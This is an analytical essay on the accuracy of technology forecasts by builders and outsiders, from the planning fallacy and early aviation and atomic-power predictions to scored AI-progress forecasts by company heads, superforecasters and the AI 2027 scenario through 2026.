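Knowing a project well can make its completion date harder to predict. A builder tends to estimate the date by adding up the time each step in the plan should take. The plan doesn't include the supplier who goes bankrupt or the part that fails for no obvious reason. Someone who doesn't know the plan has to rely on how long similar projects took, and those times already include delays. Psychologists call the builder's mistake the planning fallacy. People believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

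*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual completion dates for 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for three dates: their most accurate prediction, the date if everything went as well as possible, and the date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

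| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. The averages understate how long the students took, because they leave out four who still had not finished two semesters later.

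The students' predictions were too early but still useful. Those who predicted a longer wait usually took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The best forecast would therefore start with the student's own estimate and adjust it for how late earlier students finished. On average the students took 1.64 times as long as they had predicted, so a similar student who predicts 30 days should expect to need about 49.

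Project managers do something like this deliberately. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains how to collect a set of similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and compare the new project with them. This is called taking the outside view, and insiders can do it too. When Buehler and colleagues told people to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, the optimism disappeared.

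The essay *Planning Fallacy* claims that experienced outsiders are often much more accurate than the people carrying out a project, but outsiders have their own bias. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, observers predicting when someone else would finish a task guessed too late. They paid more attention to the other person's past delays and overcorrected.

Engineers make the same mistake as students. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. Those estimates were for repairs to existing machines. The outside view is hard to apply to a machine that nobody has built, because the forecaster has to decide which past projects count as similar. In 1901, for example, the record of powered aeroplanes contained only failures.

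Some optimism is also deliberate. The planners of the Sydney Opera House estimated in 1957 that it would open in 1963 and cost $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of such projects may offer low estimates to win political approval. Builders can also have a financial motive for pessimism. Elon University reports that Bell System employees at one point deliberately disparaged the American telephone network to lower the share prices of smaller companies that Bell wanted to buy. In either case, the public forecast is a poor guide to what the builder believed.

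*Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts in health technology, describes Tichy's analysis of two Delphi studies, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Tichy found that the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who claimed somewhat less knowledge. But optimism is an error only if events turn out worse than forecast, and the review also cites research suggesting that greater expertise improves accuracy.

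### Builders who expected too little

The planning fallacy can't be the whole explanation, because some builders were far too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright is the best-known case. In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". They flew in 1903. Great Aviation Quotes gives this wording, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* has a slightly different version with the same fifty years. In another recollection, Wright described the prediction as "not within our lifetime". He was telling the story against himself years later, so the number may not be exact, but he did have reason to be discouraged in 1901. That summer's glider had produced only about a third of the lift that the brothers had calculated from published tables.

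The Wrights then built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wing shapes and found out what was wrong. Wilbur had judged the difficulty correctly given what he knew in August 1901, but he could not allow for what he was about to learn. Outsiders did no better. In October 1903, ten weeks before the first flight, *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

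Wright added in Paris that he had avoided all prediction since, which was not quite true. Ten months earlier, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), he forecast that governments would each spend "many times $200,000" on flying machines within fifteen years, and that a good share of it would go to the brothers. He was right about the spending. In 1917 the United States Congress voted $640 million for military aircraft in a single act. But the brothers did not get the share he expected, as by then Wilbur was dead and Orville had sold the company.

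The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that atoms would not become a source of power. *The Times* reported him the next day as saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". People usually quote this without its context. He was discussing a particular method, firing protons at atoms. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus released many times the energy it brought, but fewer than one in a million hit, so the method used far more energy than it produced. He was right about that method.

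The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that a report of the speech irritated him and led him to look for another method. He soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms. Physicists started the first reactor in December 1942. Szilard had also read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which a scientist unlocks atomic energy in 1933. Wells must have been partly lucky with the year, and he took his physics from a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy. Still, Rutherford had ruled out atomic power because one method of producing it did not work, and a novelist had no reason to make that mistake.

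Other builders believed their machines would work but doubted that anybody would want them. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* collects several examples, mostly second-hand. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the telephone patent, wrote in 1875 that a talking telegraph had no commercial value at present. Thomas Edison said much the same of his phonograph. Lee De Forest, a pioneer of radio, said in 1926 that television might be technically feasible but was commercially impossible. Purple Motes' *underestimating intelligence at network edges* (2010) adds that Thomas Lockwood, a Bell engineer, thought ordinary subscribers lacked the discipline and skill to dial a number correctly.

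A successful business can make this kind of blindness worse. In 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. His company had more than seven thousand telegraph offices and carried nearly 20 million messages a year. The National Academies call this sort of failure "closed ignorance", in which a group pursuing its own goals is unwilling to recognise what might disrupt them. They suggest outside opinions as a partial remedy.

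Collections of such stories leave out the engineers who correctly predicted that a valve would work. Finding out whether expertise helps requires counting ordinary predictions too.

### Wise's count of American predictions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made over those fifty years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Wise looked separately at general technical expertise and specific expertise. An electrical engineer writing about aircraft would presumably have only the general kind.

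Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to specific expertise. Wise concluded that one expert, or non-expert, seemed to predict as well as another. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

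The subject of a prediction seems to have mattered more than the person making it. O'Reilly's *12.4 Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that Wise sorted the predictions into 18 areas. The hit rate ranged from 18% (22 forecasts about housing) to 78% (18 about new materials), with a median of 45%. Without a base rate for the same predictions, nobody can tell whether this is "much better than chance", as O'Reilly says.

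Wise's result is the strongest evidence against the builders, but the experts and the others chose their own subjects, so they may have attempted questions of different difficulty. Suppose experts are right about 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and other people are right about 70% and 30%. If three-quarters of the experts' predictions are hard and only half of the others' are, each group will be right 50% of the time, even though the experts are better at both kinds of question.

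An expert in a technology also doesn't have to be a builder. A professor could have specific expertise in electric motors without ever having worked for a company that made them. Wise's count therefore can't show whether builders' particular advantages, such as access to unpublished results and control over what happens next, improved their forecasts. It does suggest that knowledge of a field didn't help forecasters much by itself.

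### Tetlock's political experts

People who distrust experts' forecasts often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They estimated, for example, how likely a country's economy was to grow faster, grow more slowly or keep growing at the same rate. On average, they did little better than assigning equal chances to every outcome, and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists in a region or subject were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

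An engineer learns within days when a bridge or circuit fails a test, while a political commentator who misjudges an election may never have to admit it. Engineers can also run experiments to settle doubts, and they influence the outcomes they predict. Tetlock's results are therefore weak evidence of whether an engineer can predict next year's prototype. They apply better to an engineer's predictions about customers, laws and social habits decades ahead, where nobody gets quick feedback and knowledge of the machine helps less.

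Tetlock's later work tested the value of private information more directly. From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world affairs. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster* reports that the best 1 to 2% of the winning team's forecasters, called superforecasters, consistently outperformed intelligence analysts who could read classified material. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) adds that some people are consistently more accurate than others, and that requiring forecasters to give numbers prevents them from hiding behind vague words.

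Secret information was evidently not enough to beat the superforecasters, but they are a small group whom the organisers picked for their accuracy, and they are unlike most outsiders. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* describes a survey in which experts and members of the public answered the same questions about the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. The experts were overconfident. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the ranges they gave, which should have contained 75% of them. Members of the public were less accurate and even more overconfident, including those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. Expertise helped in this survey, but none of the participants were builders.

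### Pairing engineers with experts on adoption

Builders may understand a technology but misjudge how people will receive it. Savage and colleagues propose countering technical experts' overconfidence by having them work with specialists in adoption and public policy. The two groups make their judgements over several rounds, each taking account of the other's.

A simple calculation shows why technical experts on their own give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose an engineer is unsure by about two years when a device will work, and that the time from then until ordinary people use it is uncertain by about six years. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine as

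√(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.3 years

An engineer who considers only the technical problem will give a range less than a third as wide as it should be. More research on the device would hardly help, since removing all the technical uncertainty would only reduce the total from 6.3 years to 6.

In a pilot study by Savage and colleagues, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economics and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. Wider ranges can help correct a tendency to be overconfident, but any range will include the true value if it is wide enough. Only the eventual outcomes can show whether the briefings improved accuracy.

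*Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combines 16 surveys of 169 experts on the future costs of five energy technologies, and warns that who takes part and how the surveys are designed may bias the results.

### What will work, when people will use it, and what it will change

Builders have the strongest case for forecasting better than outsiders when the question is what will work next. They know which problems they have solved and which ones are holding them up. Consistent with this, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts judge a design's complexity better than its future cost, and expert forecasts in the collection that Fye and colleagues studied were successful at identifying coming events. The advantage seems to shrink when progress depends on a method nobody has tried. Rutherford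 and Wright each understood the obstacle they faced better than almost anyone alive, but both thought it would last longer than it did.

A builder's plan is a poor guide to when people will use a machine widely. *Integrated Broadband Networks* (Elton, 1991) reported claims from within the telephone industry that an optical fibre network for homes might soon cost no more than copper telephone wires and television cable combined. Large American telephone companies did not start selling home fibre connections on a large scale until the mid-2000s. An outsider who knew how long earlier networks took would probably have expected such a delay.

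Outsiders who forecast from data can also underestimate how fast a technology will improve. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic, and even the models that beat the experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* usually underestimated progress. Data from past projects can correct a builder's optimism only if the new technology develops at roughly the same pace as the earlier ones.

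Neither builders nor outsiders have been good at predicting a technology's effects on society. Wise found these predictions less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The telephone's effects, for example, were hard to predict, and many people in the nineteenth century expected it to become a kind of radio. American Heritage describes a service that Theodore Puskas started in Hungary in 1893, which sent news, concerts and lectures over the wire to more than six thousand subscribers. The business worked, but it did not develop further once real radio arrived. Historians and social scientists might have been expected to do better, but they left very few significant forecasts of the telephone's social effects. Pool thought that explaining the effects that had already happened was nearly as hard as predicting future ones.

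### What would settle the question

Nobody seems to have fairly compared builders' technology forecasts with those of outsiders. Such a comparison is hard to make with old predictions. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, point out that people who forecast repeated events can check their judgement against the results, but researchers can seldom compare a study of future technologies directly with what happened.

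To compare builders with outsiders fairly, researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions on the same day and get probabilities and dates from each. A judge would have to fix the scoring rules before anyone knew the answers. The researchers would also score forecasts based only on base rates. All the forecasts should stay private until the end, so that builders have no reason to use them to impress investors. The researchers should separately score predictions about what works, how widely people use it and what it changes, so that success at one doesn't hide failure at another. The outsiders should include ordinary engineers from other fields as well as superforecasters, because comparing builders only with superforecasters would mix up the effect of being an outsider with the effect of being unusually good at forecasting.

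The test would also have to be large. If builders were really right 50% of the time and outsiders 45%, the researchers would need about 1,600 independent forecasts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if both sides answered the same questions, but more if the questions all depended on one event, such as a fall in the price of chips.

The most informative test would ask builders to forecast their competitors' products as well as their own. If builders forecast well because they understand the technology, they should beat outsiders on both. If they succeed mainly because they control their own products, they should do well only on those. If the planning fallacy is the main problem, they should predict their own launches too early and predict everyone else's more realistically, or even too late.

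## How AI developers and outside forecasters have done since 2022

Since 2022, company heads, academics and generalist forecasters have all predicted when AI would reach particular milestones, and enough of those dates have passed to compare developers with outsiders again. The comparison is rough because the two groups seldom answered the same question and some developers judged the accuracy of their own forecasts.

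### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, that is, between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still decide what a program was for (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

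Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all professional programming, he was almost certainly wrong, but the figures usually cited are weaker evidence of this than they look. Fortune (2026) cites Microsoft's chief executive, who said AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and a study in *Science*, which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Microsoft figure dates from April 2025, a month after the forecast, and the *Science* data appear to end in 2024, so neither shows how much code AI was writing by September.

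A more charitable reading is that he meant only Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research disputes even this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, estimating that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The newest figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), covers merged code, meaning code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared codebase.

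| Date | Months after the forecast | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | – | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | 6 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% of merged code | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 10 | 70–90% | A spokesperson, to Fortune |
| May 2026 | 14 | More than 80% of merged code | Anthropic |

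Redwood's author took Amodei's forecast to imply about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That did not happen, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.65², or 0.42. The author had predicted that it would not happen and claimed to have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the 35% probability implied by Amodei's forecast. The author expected reaching 90% to take nine to fifteen months, but "more than 80%" in the fourteenth month is too imprecise to show whether it did.

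The change came later than Amodei predicted, but he was right that it would be very large. Someone who assumed in early 2025 that things would go on as before would have been much less accurate.

A high AI share of code also doesn't show that people write less code or how much more productive they are. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, people wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times what a typical engineer merged in 2024. At that output, AI's share would have to reach 87.5% for people to write no more than they did in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026) notes Anthropic's warning that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Redwood had guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as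 productive.

Nolan (2026) points out that Anthropic published its 80% figure as it prepared to go public, with a valuation of almost $1 trillion. In the same post, the company urged an industry-wide pause in AI development. A high figure is good advertising for the product and makes a pause look more urgent. Neither motive makes the figure false, but nobody outside the company has audited it.

In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. A year earlier, he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his colleagues predicted models would help people write code within five years. The two statements may be compatible, but both are recollections, which can't be used to score a forecast.

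His largest forecast is still open. He told the Council that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do on a computer, and he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. Anthropic has also predicted similarly powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

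### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of having "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", and admitted that the company might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal, by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

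Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too, but Altman's announcement set no limit on how much help was allowed. OpenAI chose the goal, measured the outcome and announced the result. The goal was also partly a plan, like General Motors' motorways, because OpenAI could move people and computers onto the project if it fell behind.

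### Two sets of dates for driverless cars

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has been forecasting driverless cars for a decade. The public record is enough to judge these three claims.

| Date | Musk's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without "a single touch" | Tesla gave no such demonstration |
| April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | None |
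| July 2025 | Tesla's robotaxis would probably reach half the US population by the end of 2025 | Rides in two areas, with a Tesla employee in the car |

Tesla opened its first small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, about five years after the date by which Elon Musk had promised a million robotaxis. The missed deadline may reflect the planning fallacy, but Tesla also had a financial incentive to predict early dates. It has sold a "Full Self-Driving" package since 2016, and people pay more readily for a feature they expect soon.

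On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions reaching to 2050. He has scored them himself every January since. He predicted that a driverless taxi service, with limits on weather and hours, would open in a major American city no earlier than 2022, and that broader services would reach ten such cities no earlier than 2025. Both predictions held. Cruise began charging for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco in June 2022, and at the end of 2025 Waymo, the largest operator, was carrying the public without drivers in five metropolitan areas.

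The wording of Brooks's predictions makes them easier to get right, though. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster who expected nothing ever to happen could get every one right. Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, which would be correct even if no freeway ever had one. His predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are riskier. He predicted, for example, that people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, between 2023 and 2027. He later said large language models fulfilled this prediction, but he had not specified what the thing would be, and language models are a form of deep learning.

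Brooks bases his dates on how much of a technology already exists at scale. Electric cars, for example, reuse a century of work on brakes, wheels and windscreen wipers, whereas almost everything needed for passenger capsules in vacuum tubes still has to be invented. Even he can be too optimistic about adoption. Engineers defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. Brooks writes that his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2% and about 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

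### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on each subject, to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. The table shows the probability that each group of forecasters gave to the results AI systems achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

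| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores. Each group may therefore have made one large mistake instead of four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts'.

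At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. Olympiad officials marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The Brier scores for that question are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, which makes the groups look similarly bad. But the experts had given the event almost four times the superforecasters' probability, which would have made a large difference to a bet at those odds.

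In February 2022, Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, published a record of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had never worked for an AI company. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Both thought it unlikely, but AI systems reached gold-level scores in 2025, so Christiano's forecast was further off. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve an olympiad's hardest problem by 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did so in 2024, though it took up to three days on some problems.

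The experts were more accurate on AI, but the Institute found no significant difference between the groups across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, so the superforecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

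Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. The tournament did not separate AI developers from other specialists, so it compares experts with generalists and provides little evidence of how well developers forecast.

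### The 2026 panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning about. In a survey published in February 2026, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% that year on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from newer results that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

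The superforecasters seem to have adjusted since 2022, when they expected slower AI progress than the experts did. By mid-2026 they expected slightly faster progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and members of the public said 2037. For AGI, under a demanding definition, superforecasters gave 2047 and experts 2050.

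Some of the questions put to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are hard to interpret. One asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute first presented as a probability. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) shows that the Institute changed the wording after readers objected. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario may still think it almost impossible that most of the panel will.

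Outside forecasters can have commercial interests too. The Institute reported in February 2026 that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to overtake superforecasters on a forecasting test by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Institute's summary was very different from its full report.

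In late 2022, outside forecasters on the public website Metaculus gave a median date of about 2040 for the first general AI system. By February 2026 they gave even odds that it would arrive by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, and by late July their median was October 2032. Nobody can score these forecasts yet because the event hasn't happened.

Still, a long drift in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts were poor. A careful forecaster's probability today should equal the average of what they expect to say later:

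p(today) = E[p(later)]

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance now and is sure to give it 50% next year should say 50% now. Individual forecasters have changed direction rather than drifting steadily like this. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) finds that the forecasters it follows mostly moved their expected dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again at the start of 2026. They may have been reacting to the same news, or to one another.

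### Marking AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, though the blog's author worked with Kokotajlo on his next forecast. The post also lists some errors. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he had predicted did not arrive.

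Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and became the lead author of AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It was never the whole team's median, and by late 2025 the members' medians ranged from about 2028 to 2033, as one of them noted in a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*.

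AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would become about 32, and AI would take over programming in late 2027.

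That 65% depends on several choices:

- The team averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power.
- METR measures the length of programming task that AI can complete. Progress on this ran at 1.04 times the scenario's pace according to the team's original model, but at only 0.66 according to the graph it had published, which contained a mistake.
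- The team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025, so progress since then looked slow against the original numbers. One of the authors made this point in a discussion on Second Thoughts.

Two readers can also judge the same forecast differently. The AI 2027 scenario forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, up from 72%. The scenario's team counted a best score of 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, called the forecast "remarkably close", citing a score of 82% that September. Anthropic reached 82% by letting its model make several attempts in parallel and choosing among them, while a single attempt scored about 77%. The scenario had not specified which method to count.

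In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in its scenario, with a central estimate of 75%. The team had also dropped the oldest predictions and changed some of its methods, so the ten-point rise from its earlier estimate does not show that AI had sped up by that much. The scenario's biggest quantitative error was predicting that the public would become more concerned about AI, since the survey the team used found no noticeable increase. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the team conceded that this did not appear to have happened.

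These forecasters graded themselves more harshly than an outsider did, whereas Kurzweil graded himself more generously. They had written down numbers in advance and published a spreadsheet of the results, so a generous grade would have been easy to challenge. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

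### People who follow AI closely

At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year's progress in AI. The 421 who answered were mostly junior people with some experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

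| Question | At the time | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
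| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These outsiders predicted capabilities well, with errors in both directions, but even they expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. This was partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. Epoch calculates that with the right figure, growth of two to three times a year would have led to at most $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

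Some questions depended on an AI developer's judgement. OpenAI, for example, rates the risks of its own models. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological and chemical risk to "high", and it did. During the year, OpenAI also dropped persuasion, one of its four risk categories, so nobody could score the question about persuasion.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, chose five kinds of task and named two feats for each, one that she thought AI was 80% likely to achieve by December 2026 and a harder one that she thought was 20% likely. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she assessed all ten predictions in August, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. AI had beaten two Pokémon games and solved every problem at the 2026 olympiad, and had probably produced a passable simple game. Nobody had documented an AI organising either a child's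 birthday party for twenty guests or a wedding for a hundred.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities implied about four easy feats and one hard one by December. By August, AI had achieved about three easy ones and arguably one hard one, in mathematics. That tally alone is close to her forecast. The difference between subjects is clearer, since AI did much better than she expected in mathematics but not in tasks that involve guests, caterers and a budget.

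Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy went wrong because she underestimated one of its inputs, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. According to a review quoted in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed progress of 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes a computer 3.7 times as effective, and the second makes it 243 times as effective. Her source had measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements.

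Redwood Research had judged Amodei too optimistic, but was itself too cautious about what came next. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revised an earlier forecast that AI would progress a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025 to "a decent amount faster".

### Builders who expect slower progress

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for years, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By early 2023 users had shown ChatGPT correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun had chosen the example himself, though he could reply that a correct answer doesn't show an understanding of physics. His broader claim, that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no deadline and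 remains unresolved. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company based on a different approach, so he now has a commercial interest in doubting language models.

Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving software team. In October 2025 he said AGI was about a decade away and that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry", as Longterm Wiki quotes him. Asked what would take ten years, he answered, "Actually making it work." He had learned from self-driving cars that each extra "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the last. Going from a good demonstration car that completes 90% of its trips safely to a product that completes 99.999% takes four more nines, or eight years if each nine takes two.

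Karpathy's argument explains Musk's missed dates better than doubts about the technology do. It fits programming less well, because a programmer can check an AI's work and throw it away, but a passenger can't undo a crash. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to AI agents in December. He had not expected to change his habits so quickly.

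### Whether the errors follow a pattern

A simple theory is that outside forecasters underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve, while developers expect people to adopt AI, and its effects to follow, sooner than they do. The table groups the main results by type of claim.

| Kind of claim | AI did more, or sooner | About right | AI did less, or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | 2022 tournament; 2026 panel on programming; LeCun on the table | AI Digest readers on most tests | AI 2027 on SWE-bench |
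| How much people use it or pay for it | AI Digest readers on revenue | Brooks on driverless taxis; AI 2027 on revenue | Amodei on code; Musk on robotaxis |
| What it changes | – | – | AI Digest readers and AI 2027 on public concern; Kokotajlo on propaganda |

The theory fits the top left and bottom right of the table. It fails on revenue, which even enthusiasts underestimated. Customers need only a subscription and an internet connection to buy AI, so it avoids most of the steps between a working machine and everyday use that delayed the Picturephone, whereas driverless cars have to go through all of them.

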